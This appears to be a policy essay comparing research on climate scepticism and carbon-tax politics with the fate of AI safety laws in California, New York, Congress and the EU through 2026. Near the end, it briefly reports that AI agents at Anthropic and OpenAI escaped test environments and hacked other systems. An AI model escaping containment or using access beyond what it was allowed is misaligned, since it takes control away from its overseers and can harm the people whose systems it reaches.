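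Populist attitudes may weaken support for climate policy even when party leaders don't campaign against it. *The role of populist attitudes in explaining climate change skepticism* (Huber, 2020) used a survey of about 4,100 Britons from spring 2016, when no large British party was campaigning against climate policy. People with stronger populist attitudes were more likely to doubt human-caused warming and to say that environmental protection had gone too far. This held on both the left and the right, though left-right ideology was a better predictor than populism. The survey shows only a correlation, and the pattern on the left may not hold elsewhere. *Populism's Many Faces* (Soysal, Kim and colleagues) studied more than 28,000 people in 26 countries and found that left-wing populism was associated with less climate scepticism.

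A 2019 survey of 1,133 Dutch people helps explain why populists oppose climate policy. It measured three suspicions: that climate scientists' evidence is unreliable, that politicians talk about climate change for political gain, and that some people profit financially from climate policy. Populists were more likely to hold all three. Distrust of the evidence accounted for most of the link between populism and opposition to climate policy, and suspicion of politicians accounted for some of it. The belief that some people profit had no significant effect of its own. If AI is similar, voters who think the scientists are unreliable probably won't support a safety law, but those who only think Anthropic would make money from it may still do so.

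### What party leaders did

American party leaders did not always disagree about the climate. In 1988 George H. W. Bush, the Republican candidate for president, promised to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". Republican voters became much more sceptical from the 1990s onwards.

*Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2020) examined how news coverage of politicians affected climate scepticism. Merkley and Stecula combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of scepticism from 1986 to 2014, and used software to track what the news reported politicians saying about climate change. Scepticism, including among Republicans, tended to rise after Democratic politicians featured more prominently in climate news. They call this a backlash, in which Republicans heard Democratic leaders promoting a cause and turned against it. Their experiment with 3,000 Americans provided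 further evidence that the messages caused the scepticism.

If party messages cause doubt, the people who hear the most of them should doubt the most. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found this pattern among American conservatives. Following the news was perhaps the strongest predictor of their climate scepticism, but it had no effect on whether they rejected evolution, another subject on which scientists agree. These conservatives had followed the public debate about the climate and learned from it which side they were supposed to be on.

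In Germany, by contrast, the AfD, a far-right party that opposes climate policy, seems to have attracted people who were already sceptical. Knollenborg and Sommer (2023), in *Diverging Beliefs on Climate Change and Climate Policy*, followed voters who switched to the AfD and found that their climate views hardly changed. The difference from the United States may arise because Germany has more parties. A German sceptic can find one that already agrees with them, whereas a lifelong Republican voter is more likely to stay and adopt the party's position.

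In the United States, then, party leadership probably did more damage to climate policy than conspiracy belief did, though the two are hard to separate because politicians spread the conspiracy theory. Brief experiments such as van der Linden's can't show what happens when a party repeats a claim for thirty years.

The climate record suggests that if Republicans hear about the danger of AI mainly from Democrats, many will come to doubt it, whatever they think of AI now. Campaigners for AI rules therefore have reason to worry about who supports them. Trump has already blamed Democrats for the panic over AI. But the Republican senators Cruz and Hawley have each criticised AI companies or voiced fear of AI, which makes it harder to present AI safety as a Democratic cause.

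Americans also underestimate how popular climate policies are. *Can homophily explain public underestimation of climate policy support?* (2026) reports that people of every age group, race, sex, education level and party underestimated public support by more than 20 percentage points on average. Republicans and regular viewers of Fox News underestimated it by 25 to 40 points, depending on the policy. A senator who made the same mistake about AI might think a safety law was politically risky when most of their voters wanted it.

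### Doubting a problem because of its remedy

Some people may call a danger a hoax because they dislike what others want to do about it. Psychologists call this solution aversion. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, had Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century. Some participants then read about addressing the problem with a carbon tax or other government regulation, and others about a free-market approach such as innovative green technology.

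*Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (Duke Today, 2014) reports that 22% of Republicans who read a temperature forecast along with a proposal for regulation believed temperatures would rise at least as much as forecast, compared with 55% of those who read the same forecast with a free-market proposal. Democrats' beliefs did not depend on the policy, but liberals reacted similarly on the subject of crime. Supporters of gun control were more likely to play down how often violent home break-ins happen when the proposed solution was looser gun laws.

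Each experiment had only 120 to 188 participants. If about 40 Republicans read each version of the climate policy, the true gap could easily be from 13 to 53 points. A gap of 33 points also looks suspiciously large beside recent results. Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) tested ten well-known messages on 13,544 Americans in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*. The six that affected several attitudes moved them by only 1 to 4 points, with little difference between the parties. Solution aversion probably exists, but its effect may be much smaller than the original experiment suggests.

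The idea still offers another explanation for the accusation that AI safety is a pretext for control. Dragu and Strom dislike government supervision of AI, which may make them quicker to believe that someone exaggerated the danger. On this view, a campaigner who pairs every warning with a call for an international authority will convince fewer conservatives of the danger than one who talks about stronger network security or making companies pay for the damage they cause. Nobody seems to have repeated Campbell and Kay's experiment with AI, but Engagious's conservative groups, who disliked "more regulation" but backed an off switch and compulsory safety tests, reacted roughly as the theory predicts.

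A left-wing critic could react the same way to a different remedy. If someone argues that AI is dangerous, so a careful American company must build it first, people who dislike large companies have a motive to doubt the danger.

Convincing people that a problem is real also doesn't guarantee that they will support policies to address it. A pooled analysis of 76 experiments with about 76,000 Americans found that attempts to change climate attitudes had a very small effect on average, and a smaller effect on support for policies than on belief in climate change. The gap between belief and policy support can be large, as it is for carbon taxes.

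### Carbon taxes that paid people back

Economists have long recommended taxing carbon and returning the money to the public. Fuel becomes more expensive, but everyone receives the same payment, so people who burn less than average come out ahead. The scheme should appeal to people who don't trust the government to spend the money well, because the government doesn't keep it.

France had a carbon tax but did not return the revenue in this way. In November 2018, with another increase due in January, protesters in yellow high-visibility vests blocked roads across the country. The government cancelled the increase within weeks. In early 2019, Thomas Douenne and Adrien Fabre surveyed about 3,000 French people on a higher tax that would pay every adult €110 a year. A couple whose fuel cost €150 more would get €220 back and be €70 better off.

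*Yellow Vests, Pessimistic Beliefs, and Carbon Tax Aversion* (2022) estimates that about 70% of households would have gained from the carbon tax plan, but only 14% of respondents expected to gain. About 70% of respondents rejected the plan, 10% accepted it, and most doubted that it would help the environment.

Douenne and Fabre also used details of each household to tell people whether they would probably gain or lose from the tax. Opponents tended to dismiss the news that they would probably gain. The few people who came to believe it became much more supportive, so the money mattered to them. The survey could not show whether opponents distrusted the government, were unsure about the calculation, or had already made up their minds against the tax.

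A skeptic might say that people will believe in a payment once it reaches their bank account. Canada and Switzerland had real payments, and Matto Mildenberger, Erick Lachapelle, Kathryn Harrison and Isabelle Stadelmann-Steffen studied both in *Limited impacts of carbon tax rebate programmes on public support for carbon pricing* (2022). They interviewed the same Canadians five times, before, during and after the introduction of the federal carbon charge in 2019. Many people in both countries did not know that they received a rebate, and those who did tended to underestimate it. (The Swiss get theirs as a deduction from their health insurance bills, which is easy to miss.)

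When researchers told people the true amount of their rebate, support rose modestly in Switzerland. In Canada it did not rise and may have fallen, especially among Conservative voters. People's views of the rebate depended more on which party they supported than on how much money they received.

Canada's consumer carbon charge began at 20 Canadian dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide and reached 80 dollars in 2024. The government returned about 90% of the money to households. In October 2023 it exempted home heating oil for three years, which mostly helped the Atlantic provinces and made it harder to argue that the charge left ordinary people better off. The Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, campaigned to "axe the tax". Mark Carney, a Liberal who had once promoted carbon pricing, became prime minister on 14 March 2025 and cut the charge to zero from 1 April. British Columbia, which had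 taxed carbon since 2008, dropped its consumer tax on the same day. Carney kept the separate carbon price for large industrial plants.

Canadians could turn against the charge without thinking climate change was a hoax. They saw the price of petrol every week but had to trust other people's calculations about the rebate. Malcolm Fairbrother, Ingemar Johansson Sevä and Joakim Kulin found a similar problem across 23 European countries in *Political trust and the relationship between climate change beliefs and support for fossil fuel taxes* (2019). Most Europeans believed in climate change, but far fewer wanted higher taxes on fossil fuels. Belief in climate change was associated with support for the taxes mainly among people who trusted politicians, and in countries where such trust was common. Hetherington's theory predicts this pattern for policies that require sacrifice. A warning can therefore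 convince the public that a problem is real and still produce little support for a law to address it.

Kulin and colleagues (2020) found that nationalism was more closely linked to Europeans' views on climate policy than political trust, environmental values or left-right ideology were. The link was strongest in western European countries where nationalist parties had recently done well. In the AI debate, the nationalist objection is that rules would let China take the lead. This objection already divides Americans who agree that AI is dangerous, and making the regulator more trustworthy would not address it.

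### When the industry raises the alarm

Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway's *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) describes how a small group of well-known American physicists helped to cast doubt on the harm from tobacco smoke, acid rain, the hole in the ozone layer and finally global warming. Industry supported much of this work, but Oreskes and Conway think the physicists' main motive was political. They had spent the Cold War opposing communism and saw environmental regulation as a step towards it. On this account, the physicists are an example of solution aversion among experts. *Climate change denial skepticism*, a review of the research, traces organised denial to conservative organisations and the energy industry in the mid-twentieth century.

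Exxon stressed uncertainty about global warming in public, but Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Oreskes showed in 2023 that most of the warming forecasts its own scientists made between 1977 and 2003 had proved accurate.

Oil companies publicly cast doubt on climate change, whereas the leading AI companies have done nearly the reverse by announcing the danger of AI themselves. A person who thinks oil companies lie has a reason to believe climate scientists, but distrust of AI companies can raise or lower belief in the danger. Exxon's files helped the case for climate policy because they showed that the company privately believed what it publicly questioned. An equivalent leak showing that an AI company privately doubted its own warnings would help the people who call those warnings marketing.

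The AI industry is also less united than the oil industry was in the 1990s. Anthropic and OpenAI warn of catastrophe, while the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells chips to both, plays down the risk. Opponents of regulation therefore have plenty of money, including that of the campaign operation Sacks has endorsed, even without a campaign of denial by the companies that build the models.

Companies' public warnings about AI are weaker evidence of how they will treat a particular law. ExxonMobil said for years that it supported a carbon tax. In 2021 undercover reporters from Greenpeace's investigative unit recorded Keith McCoy, an ExxonMobil lobbyist, saying that such a tax would never pass and that supporting it gave the company "a talking point". ExxonMobil's chief executive said the remarks did not represent its position. An AI company can similarly favour regulation in general but oppose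 each bill as badly drafted, as OpenAI and Google did with California's Senate Bill 1047. Opposing one bill proves little, because some bills are badly drafted, but a company that has never supported a binding rule deserves more suspicion.

The reversal also does nothing to stop AI from becoming a party issue. Republicans turned against climate policy after hearing Democrats promote it, and they could do the same with AI rules even if every AI company supported them. AI companies also keep building what they warn about, a problem that climate scientists mostly avoided. Attari and colleagues' work on advocates with large carbon footprints suggests that people will hold this against the companies.

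### Which climate policies lasted

Ozone depletion never produced a large movement of sceptics. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences reported that CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, were damaging the ozone layer. The science was still uncertain, but by 1978 the United States had acted to ban CFCs in aerosols. Stronger evidence came in 1985, and in 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol to phase them out. Most people noticed only that their spray cans had changed. Some companies and officials tried to cast doubt on the science, but they were isolated. Hornsey and colleagues point out that substitutes were already in development and that switching cost relatively little, so nobody had much reason to pay for a long campaign.

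Rules that put the cost on producers have generally provoked less anger than charges on households. The survey that Fairbrother and colleagues used also asked Europeans about banning the least efficient household appliances, and many more supported this than supported higher fuel taxes. Economists usually think a tax would cut emissions more cheaply than a ban, but a customer who pays slightly more for a fridge because of a ban doesn't see that cost listed separately.

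Washington State has tried both approaches. Voters rejected a carbon tax in 2016 and a carbon fee in 2018. In 2021 the legislature instead required large polluters and fuel suppliers to buy permits for their emissions. Opponents called this a hidden petrol tax and forced a vote on repeal in 2024, but about 62% of voters chose to keep it. The policy's design may not fully explain the different result. Oil companies had spent around $30 million against the 2018 fee but largely stayed out of the 2024 campaign, and by then permit revenue was funding projects that people would have lost under repeal.

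The Swiss, who trust their government more than most people do, made a similar choice. In 2021 they narrowly rejected a law that would have raised charges on fuel and air travel. In 2023, 59% approved a climate law based on targets and subsidies.

A standard can also provoke a backlash if it affects people at home. In 2023 the German government proposed that new heating systems should run mostly on renewable energy. Homeowners feared they would have to buy expensive heat pumps, and the government weakened the plan before it passed. An order to switch off an AI system that people rely on would carry the same risk of backlash.

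Low visibility has not protected American climate rules from a hostile government. The United States has set fuel economy standards for cars since the 1970s, and they survived several changes of the party in power. In July 2025 Congress cut the fine for breaking them to zero, so the standards remained law but companies could ignore them without penalty. The same budget law ended the tax credit for electric cars and shortened those for wind and solar power, which Democrats had passed in 2022 with no Republican votes.

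In January 2026 the United States left the Paris Agreement, the main international climate treaty, for the second time. In February the Environmental Protection Agency repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, along with the greenhouse gas limits for cars and trucks based on it. Trump calls climate change a con, but the agency justified the repeal mainly on legal grounds, arguing that the Clean Air Act had never given it the power to set those limits. Its earlier rules were open to this argument because Congress wrote the act in 1970 mostly to address other kinds of pollution.

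A less famous climate law has done better. In December 2020 Congress ordered an 85% cut in HFCs, the gases that replaced CFCs but turned out to warm the planet. Both parties voted for it, Trump signed it as part of a spending package, and the 2025 budget law left the cut in place. American chemical companies, bootleggers in Yandle's sense, had lobbied for the law because they made the substitutes. Suspicious voters could question the law because of that lobbying, but the companies' support also gave Republicans a reason to keep it. A safety law that suited some AI companies might survive in the same way.

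## What happened to AI laws while the accusation spread

American legislators began voting on AI safety rules in 2024, two years before Trump called the danger a hoax. If the accusation has seriously harmed such rules, they should have done worse as it spread, and opponents should have used it to explain their votes.

### California's veto and the laws that followed

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. It covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. If a model helped cause mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage, the state's attorney general could have sued. Both houses passed the bill by large majorities, but Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

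Newsom argued in his veto message that a law covering only the largest models could give the public false confidence, because a smaller model might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a company was using its model for anything risky. He did not say that anybody had invented the danger. OpenAI had argued that Congress should make the rules instead, and the AI scientist Fei-Fei Li had warned that the bill would hurt university research and freely available models.

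Suspicion did play a part in the debate. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from Silicon Valley, complained that the bill concentrated on hypothetical existential risks and neglected present harms such as discrimination. Her complaint was close to the charge that risk warnings are a distraction. The online publication Pirate Wires reported that Dan Hendrycks, whose organisation had co-sponsored the bill, had also co-founded a company selling AI safety tools, which might have gained customers if the bill had passed. Hendrycks gave up his shares and challenged the investors who opposed the bill to do the same. The bill failed despite this financial show of good faith, so doubts about his motives were probably not its main problem.

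Newsom then asked a group of experts, including Li, to suggest a better approach. A year after the veto, he signed Senate Bill 53, also by Wiener. It makes large developers publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers, but it doesn't require outside audits or a way to shut models down. Anthropic endorsed it. New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law and cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million.

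Newsom signed SB 53 about two weeks before Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to seek regulatory capture, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act two months after, so the accusation stopped neither law. This is only weak evidence that such accusations are harmless, because two Democratic governors had little reason to listen to Trump's AI adviser. But both governors did listen to complaints about cost, and they dropped or softened the requirements that companies disliked most while keeping the rest.

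### The fight over who may regulate

Since 2025, Congress has argued more about whether federal law should override state AI laws, known as pre-emption, than about whether AI is dangerous. Supporters of pre-emption say a company can't sensibly follow fifty different sets of rules. Critics reply that Congress would abolish the country's only binding rules and put little in their place.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Sacks and Cruz supported the ban, but the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. Trump tried again in December, when he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them.

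The administration was already suspicious of companies that ask for rules. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President J. D. Vance said that when a huge established company asks for safety regulation, governments should consider whether the regulation would benefit the public or the company. But the main arguments for overriding state laws were about start-ups, conflicting rules and China, and they did not depend on whether warnings about AI were sincere.

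The most detailed federal proposal came on 4 June 2026 from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes a 269-page draft that would have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind and frozen state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and labour unions and consumer advocates also opposed it. One safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). These opponents wanted more regulation than the draft offered, so their opposition did not depend on thinking the danger was a hoax.

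Trump signed an executive order on AI that month, after scaling back the 90-day review of new models that the White House had first considered. By the summer of 2026, before he called the warnings a hoax, he had weakened his plan and Congress had passed no safety law.

### Republicans after the hoax posts

On 14 September, the day of Trump's first hoax post, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that senators were negotiating a bill that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. On the night Amodei's essay came out, the Senate Republican leader, John Thune, had spoken to the Democrat Amy Klobuchar about their legislation. *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (Associated Press, 2026) quotes Thune as saying that Congress could put guardrails around the most serious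 threats without harming the country's position in the AI race.

Many Republicans openly rejected the president's claim. More than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the broadcaster MS NOW they took AI's risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Senator Thom Tillis said, "It's not a hoax." Senator Kevin Cramer called Trump's view "the least popular position in America", and Senator John Kennedy worried about "The Terminator risk". Representative Ralph Norman, who usually stays close to Trump, also said he didn't see the concerns as a hoax.

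A dozen is a small share of the roughly 270 Republicans in Congress, and telling a reporter that AI is risky doesn't commit anyone to voting for a bill. But Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House and the most senior Republican who defended Trump, softened the president's claim. He said Trump meant only that "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years". Johnson also voiced a suspicion of his own, saying that the election was 49 days away and that "a catastrophe is created, the media gets spun up."

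Other Republicans were suspicious of the companies. On 23 September, Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) quoted Cruz, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for technology, saying that much of the alarm "appeared to be rent-seeking by giant companies" that wanted to lock out competitors. Senator Rick Scott said that when he was governor of Florida, businesses that asked him for regulation had wanted less competition. Senator Ted Budd wondered whether AI companies were creating demand for security products they would later sell. Earlier that month, Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell". His two remarks are compatible, since a company can exploit a real danger, but they would lead a legislator towards different bills.

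On 29 September Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill creating an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. The board would set binding standards. Developers would have to give it new models at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was at immediate risk. Warner asked for unanimous consent, a shortcut that skips debate and fails if a single senator objects, and Cruz objected. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), he thought the bill gave the board and the department too much authority, wanted a role for "independent judges", insisted that a federal law had to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and described AI as a race with China.

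These reasons do not include a belief that the danger is imaginary. Cruz said he shared the concerns about safety and was still working with Thune and Klobuchar on a catastrophic-risk bill. He may dislike a powerful board because he worries that big companies would control it or that officials would abuse it, though conservatives objected to new agencies long before anyone worried about AI. Somebody would probably have blocked Warner's request anyway, because the bill was so new that it had no number.

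Suspicion of the companies was also the best argument for the bill. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored it, asked whether companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" would regulate themselves at the expense of their share price. He and Scott both thought AI companies put money first, but Scott concluded that Congress should ignore the companies' requests for regulation, while Schatz concluded that Congress should regulate them.

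### What the president did instead

Trump had lunch with AI executives, including Amodei, Huang and Zuckerberg, on the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill. Afterwards the White House released a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", signed by Trump and the executives. It made each company responsible for the safety of its own technology and said that turning the steps into law might make sense "over time". When a reporter asked why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, Trump said, "Because they're outstanding people."

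This answer is hard to reconcile with a belief that the same executives had taken part in a hoax two weeks earlier. Trump's other statements suggest that the accusation was not the basis of his policy. On 13 September, the day before his first hoax post, he told reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins with AI wins" and that "we can put guardrails", but that "negative forces" were raising things that wouldn't happen (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*).

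On 19 September he called the campaign against AI a Democratic hoax and, in the same post, promised an "AI Force" and a new AI czar. The Washington Examiner reported that on 4 October he announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. A task force can coordinate what agencies do, but new legal duties for companies generally require an act of Congress. In early November, according to Reuters, he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

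Trump's November remarks therefore look less like a change of mind than they first did. He accepted guardrails in principle both before and after the hoax posts, and opposed binding federal rules throughout. He may have stopped using the word "hoax" because it was unpopular, but that did not make a law more likely.

The proposal based on the gravest view of AI's danger has also made no progress. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to *Reason* magazine, the bill would outlaw AI far more capable than people and systems that show listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. In a Senate speech in early December, Sanders called AI a "national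 emergency" and again asked for a pause and a ban.

| Measure | Main content | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Safety plans, audits, ability to shut models down | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Published safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53, with faster incident reports | Signed; takes effect in January 2027 |
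| Executive order on state laws | Court challenges and threats to funding | Signed in December 2025 |
| Executive order on AI | Weaker than the 90-day review first considered | Signed in June 2026 |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft | Audits, three-year freeze on state laws | Not enacted |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Duty of care, power to block models, override of state laws | Not enacted |
| Warner's AI Safety Board bill | Binding standards, access to models before release | Blocked on 29 September; not enacted |
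| Joint Commitment | Voluntary promises by companies | Signed on 29 September 2026 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban, pause and new department | Introduced; not enacted |

If Congress does not pass a federal bill before the new members arrive in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it, but they will have better odds. Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, and at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts changed hands, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). Trump still has his veto, however, according to *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026).

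In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, written the morning after the election, Hashim (2026) thought that Democrats might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives. Four Republican senators who think the danger is real could then give a bill the 60 votes that most bills require and help send it to Trump's desk, but overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. Hashim expects a bill on the most powerful models to pass in the first months of 2027, and thinks Trump might even sign it.

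### Why opposition to data centres survived the same charge

Trump also called the campaign against data centres a hoax. In his 19 September post, he wrote that the attack on AI had started with a "crazed" attack on data centres, which largely failed once communities saw the salaries and tax revenue. Stan (2026), in *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails*, compared this claim with a New York Times and Siena College survey of 1,503 likely voters, in which 61% opposed building data centres to power AI, including 75% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans.

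The survey shows that Trump was wrong to blame the opposition on Democrats alone. It can't show whether his accusation changed anyone's mind, because the newspaper published the survey on 15 September, four days before he made the accusation in detail. The ballots of 3 November are better evidence. Voters approved bans or restrictions in at least 38 jurisdictions, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026). CNBC counted 41 measures in ten states, and the industry's only victory was in Harwood, North Dakota. Places where residents had organised against a data centre were more likely to hold such a vote, so these results exaggerate opposition nationwide. Still, the industry should have won more than once if the hoax accusation had been powerful.

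The first reason for this resistance is that people can see how a data centre affects them. Opponents complain about electricity bills, water and air pollution. Residents can check their own bills and see the building down the road without having to trust Hinton's estimate of the odds of catastrophe. Because the complaints are their own, they also have no reason to suspect a hoax.

People could also act on their opinion directly. The vote was a few weeks away, concerned one question, and took effect without approval from the Speaker, a Senate committee or the president. Opponents of data centres could win without most Republicans. The parties were 28 points apart in the Times survey, about the same gap as on whether AI's risks are "very serious" in the Economist's September poll, but nearly half of Republicans and most Democrats together are more than enough for a local majority. A national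 safety law with the same support would still have to get past the Senate's 60-vote threshold and a veto.

Some Republican politicians responded to voters' anger about data centres. Mike Rogers, the Republican Senate candidate in Michigan, called for a one-year halt to new data centres in the state, and Senator Jon Husted of Ohio sponsored a bill to make data centres pay for their utilities, according to ABC News' *Trump breaks with many Republican midterm candidates, voters on key tech issues* (2026). Governor Greg Abbott of Texas said the data centre companies had dug their own grave. Abbott still lost to a Democrat who had promised an immediate moratorium, and Husted lost to Sherrod Brown, who had called him "the face of data centers". Neither result proves much about AI, since voters were also angry about prices, corruption and the conflict with Iran. Hashim thinks AI decided few votes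 outside local races and ballot measures.

The Republican House passed a bill on data centres' electricity costs in the week of Trump's first hoax post. It then adjourned early until after the election without passing an AI safety bill. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that some House Democrats had asked Speaker Johnson to delay the break until AI safeguards passed.

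Campaigners for safety laws can only partly repeat this success. Some harms from AI are already visible, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, and a state can put a simple question about AI on the ballot. But voters can't see for themselves whether a model might escape human control. Restricting data centres is also a poor substitute for a safety law. Casey Newton, the technology journalist whose argument Newsroom America summarises, notes that AI companies can build elsewhere. Goldman Sachs told investors that short-term moratoriums might affect about 45% of planned growth in US capacity. That would slow companies down, but it wouldn't require them to test their models.

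### Other explanations for the missing federal law

At least five other things could explain why Congress has not passed a safety law, and each would leave different traces.

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| The accusation | Talks break down after September 2026, and opponents say the danger is invented |
| Competition with China | Opponents object to delay, and accept rules that don't slow development |
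| Industry money | Bills fail or shrink where companies object, and pass where they don't |
| Party discipline | Republicans follow Trump, and bills wait until he changes his mind or loses Congress |
| Divided preferences | Most legislators want a law, but no single bill suits enough of them |
| Ordinary gridlock | Congress fails on unrelated technology bills too, and states act first |

Gridlock explains the years before 2026 fairly well. In 2024 a bipartisan Senate group recommended that the country spend at least $32 billion on developing AI and building safeguards, and little followed. A bill to protect children online has stalled repeatedly, though both parties support it. Scott, who told Raw Story that companies want regulation to keep out competitors, also told the Associated Press that he expected nothing from Congress because it hadn't managed to pass a budget either. But Congress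 acted quickly in the financial crisis of 2008 and in the pandemic, and Warner says it never does anything "until we have a holy heck moment". September 2026 looked like such a moment, so something other than gridlock must have prevented a law.

Disagreement about what an AI law should contain is the most likely reason Congress hasn't passed one. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reports that members had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September. House Democrats rejected the Obernolte–Trahan draft, which overrode state laws, and Cruz rejected Warner's bill partly because it left the patchwork of state laws alone. Legislators who all fear AI can keep rejecting each other's bills like this for years. The 99–1 vote in 2025 showed little support for overriding state laws with nothing in return. Later drafts offered audits or a power to block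 models in exchange, but they still hadn't passed.

Opponents raised China more consistently than any other objection. Trump, Cruz and Budd all used it, and Trump did so before, during and after the weeks when he talked about a hoax. It was not decisive, though, because not all Republicans opposed rules that would delay a release. In September, Senator Josh Hawley called for compulsory tests before release on grounds of national security. His "populist push" against AI had exposed a split in the party, according to Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026). The China argument also failed to protect data centres, which Trump had defended as a matter of national security.

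Industry money is easier to see in the states and the White House than in Congress. Companies objected to SB 1047, the first version of the RAISE Act and the 90-day review, and the executive vetoed or weakened each one. In November 2025 a campaign group funded by technology investors chose Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress, as its first target. In *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified*, Wilkins (2026) argues that fear of such spending kept both parties from using the public's distrust of AI companies before the midterms. But the companies did not all agree. Anthropic and OpenAI asked for government oversight in September and did not get it. In November the pro-AI groups won very little for their money. If fear of their spending was the main obstacle, a law should pass more easily in 2027.

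Party discipline had more effect on the House agenda than on Republicans' opinions. Republicans contradicted Trump in interviews, and Thune and Cruz kept negotiating. But Johnson, as Speaker, decided what the House would vote on, and he could keep a popular bill off the floor without persuading any of his colleagues that the danger was a hoax. He largely deferred to the White House and promised only that Congress would "continue to assess and further deliberate".

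The hoax accusation is the weakest explanation for what happened to AI laws. The Senate talks continued after 14 September, the opponent who blocked Warner's bill said he shared the concern about safety, and rules had been failing or shrinking for two years before the president used the word "hoax". The milder charge that companies want to lock out competitors is a better explanation, because the chairman of the relevant committee made it six days before he blocked a bill. But he gave other reasons for blocking it on the Senate floor, and he had wanted to override state laws for more than a year.

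The accusation may have set supporters back a few months, but it is unlikely to have prevented a law that would otherwise have passed. The best argument for a larger effect is the timing. Public alarm was at its highest in mid-September, the House was about to leave, and if Trump had asked for a law that week, he might well have got one. By calling the danger a hoax, he made it easier for Johnson to send the House home. But Trump could have opposed a law by citing only China, as he had the day before, and Johnson would probably have deferred to him anyway.

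The next Congress will be a better test of how much suspicion matters. If Democrats and Republicans agree on what to do about state laws but Republicans then reject the bill as a gift to Anthropic, it matters more than it has seemed to so far. If the bill passes and Trump signs it, his hoax claim was never much of an obstacle.

### The European Union

The European Parliament approved the European Union's AI Act in March 2024, before any of this began, by 523 votes to 46. Its duties for general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, began to apply in August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the accompanying code of practice lists loss of human control as one of them. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million,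 whichever is higher.

The Commission seems ready to use these powers. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after both companies disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The companies' best defence may be the Act's exemption for research, which some lawyers think covers such tests.

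No European head of government seems to have called AI risk a hoax, and no large European party has campaigned on the idea. The politician who has come closest to promoting it in Europe is an American, Vance, who warned European leaders there about self-interested companies. European critics such as Kayser-Bril call the risk warnings a distraction, but they want a stronger Act, so their suspicion puts pressure on the Commission to tighten it.

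European politicians have still tried to weaken the Act, using arguments about competitiveness. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for general-purpose models in late 2023, partly to protect European start-ups. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as choosing whom to hire, by up to 16 months. Meta refused to sign the code of practice, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Opponents of regulation can evidently make progress without claiming that warnings about AI risk are a hoax.

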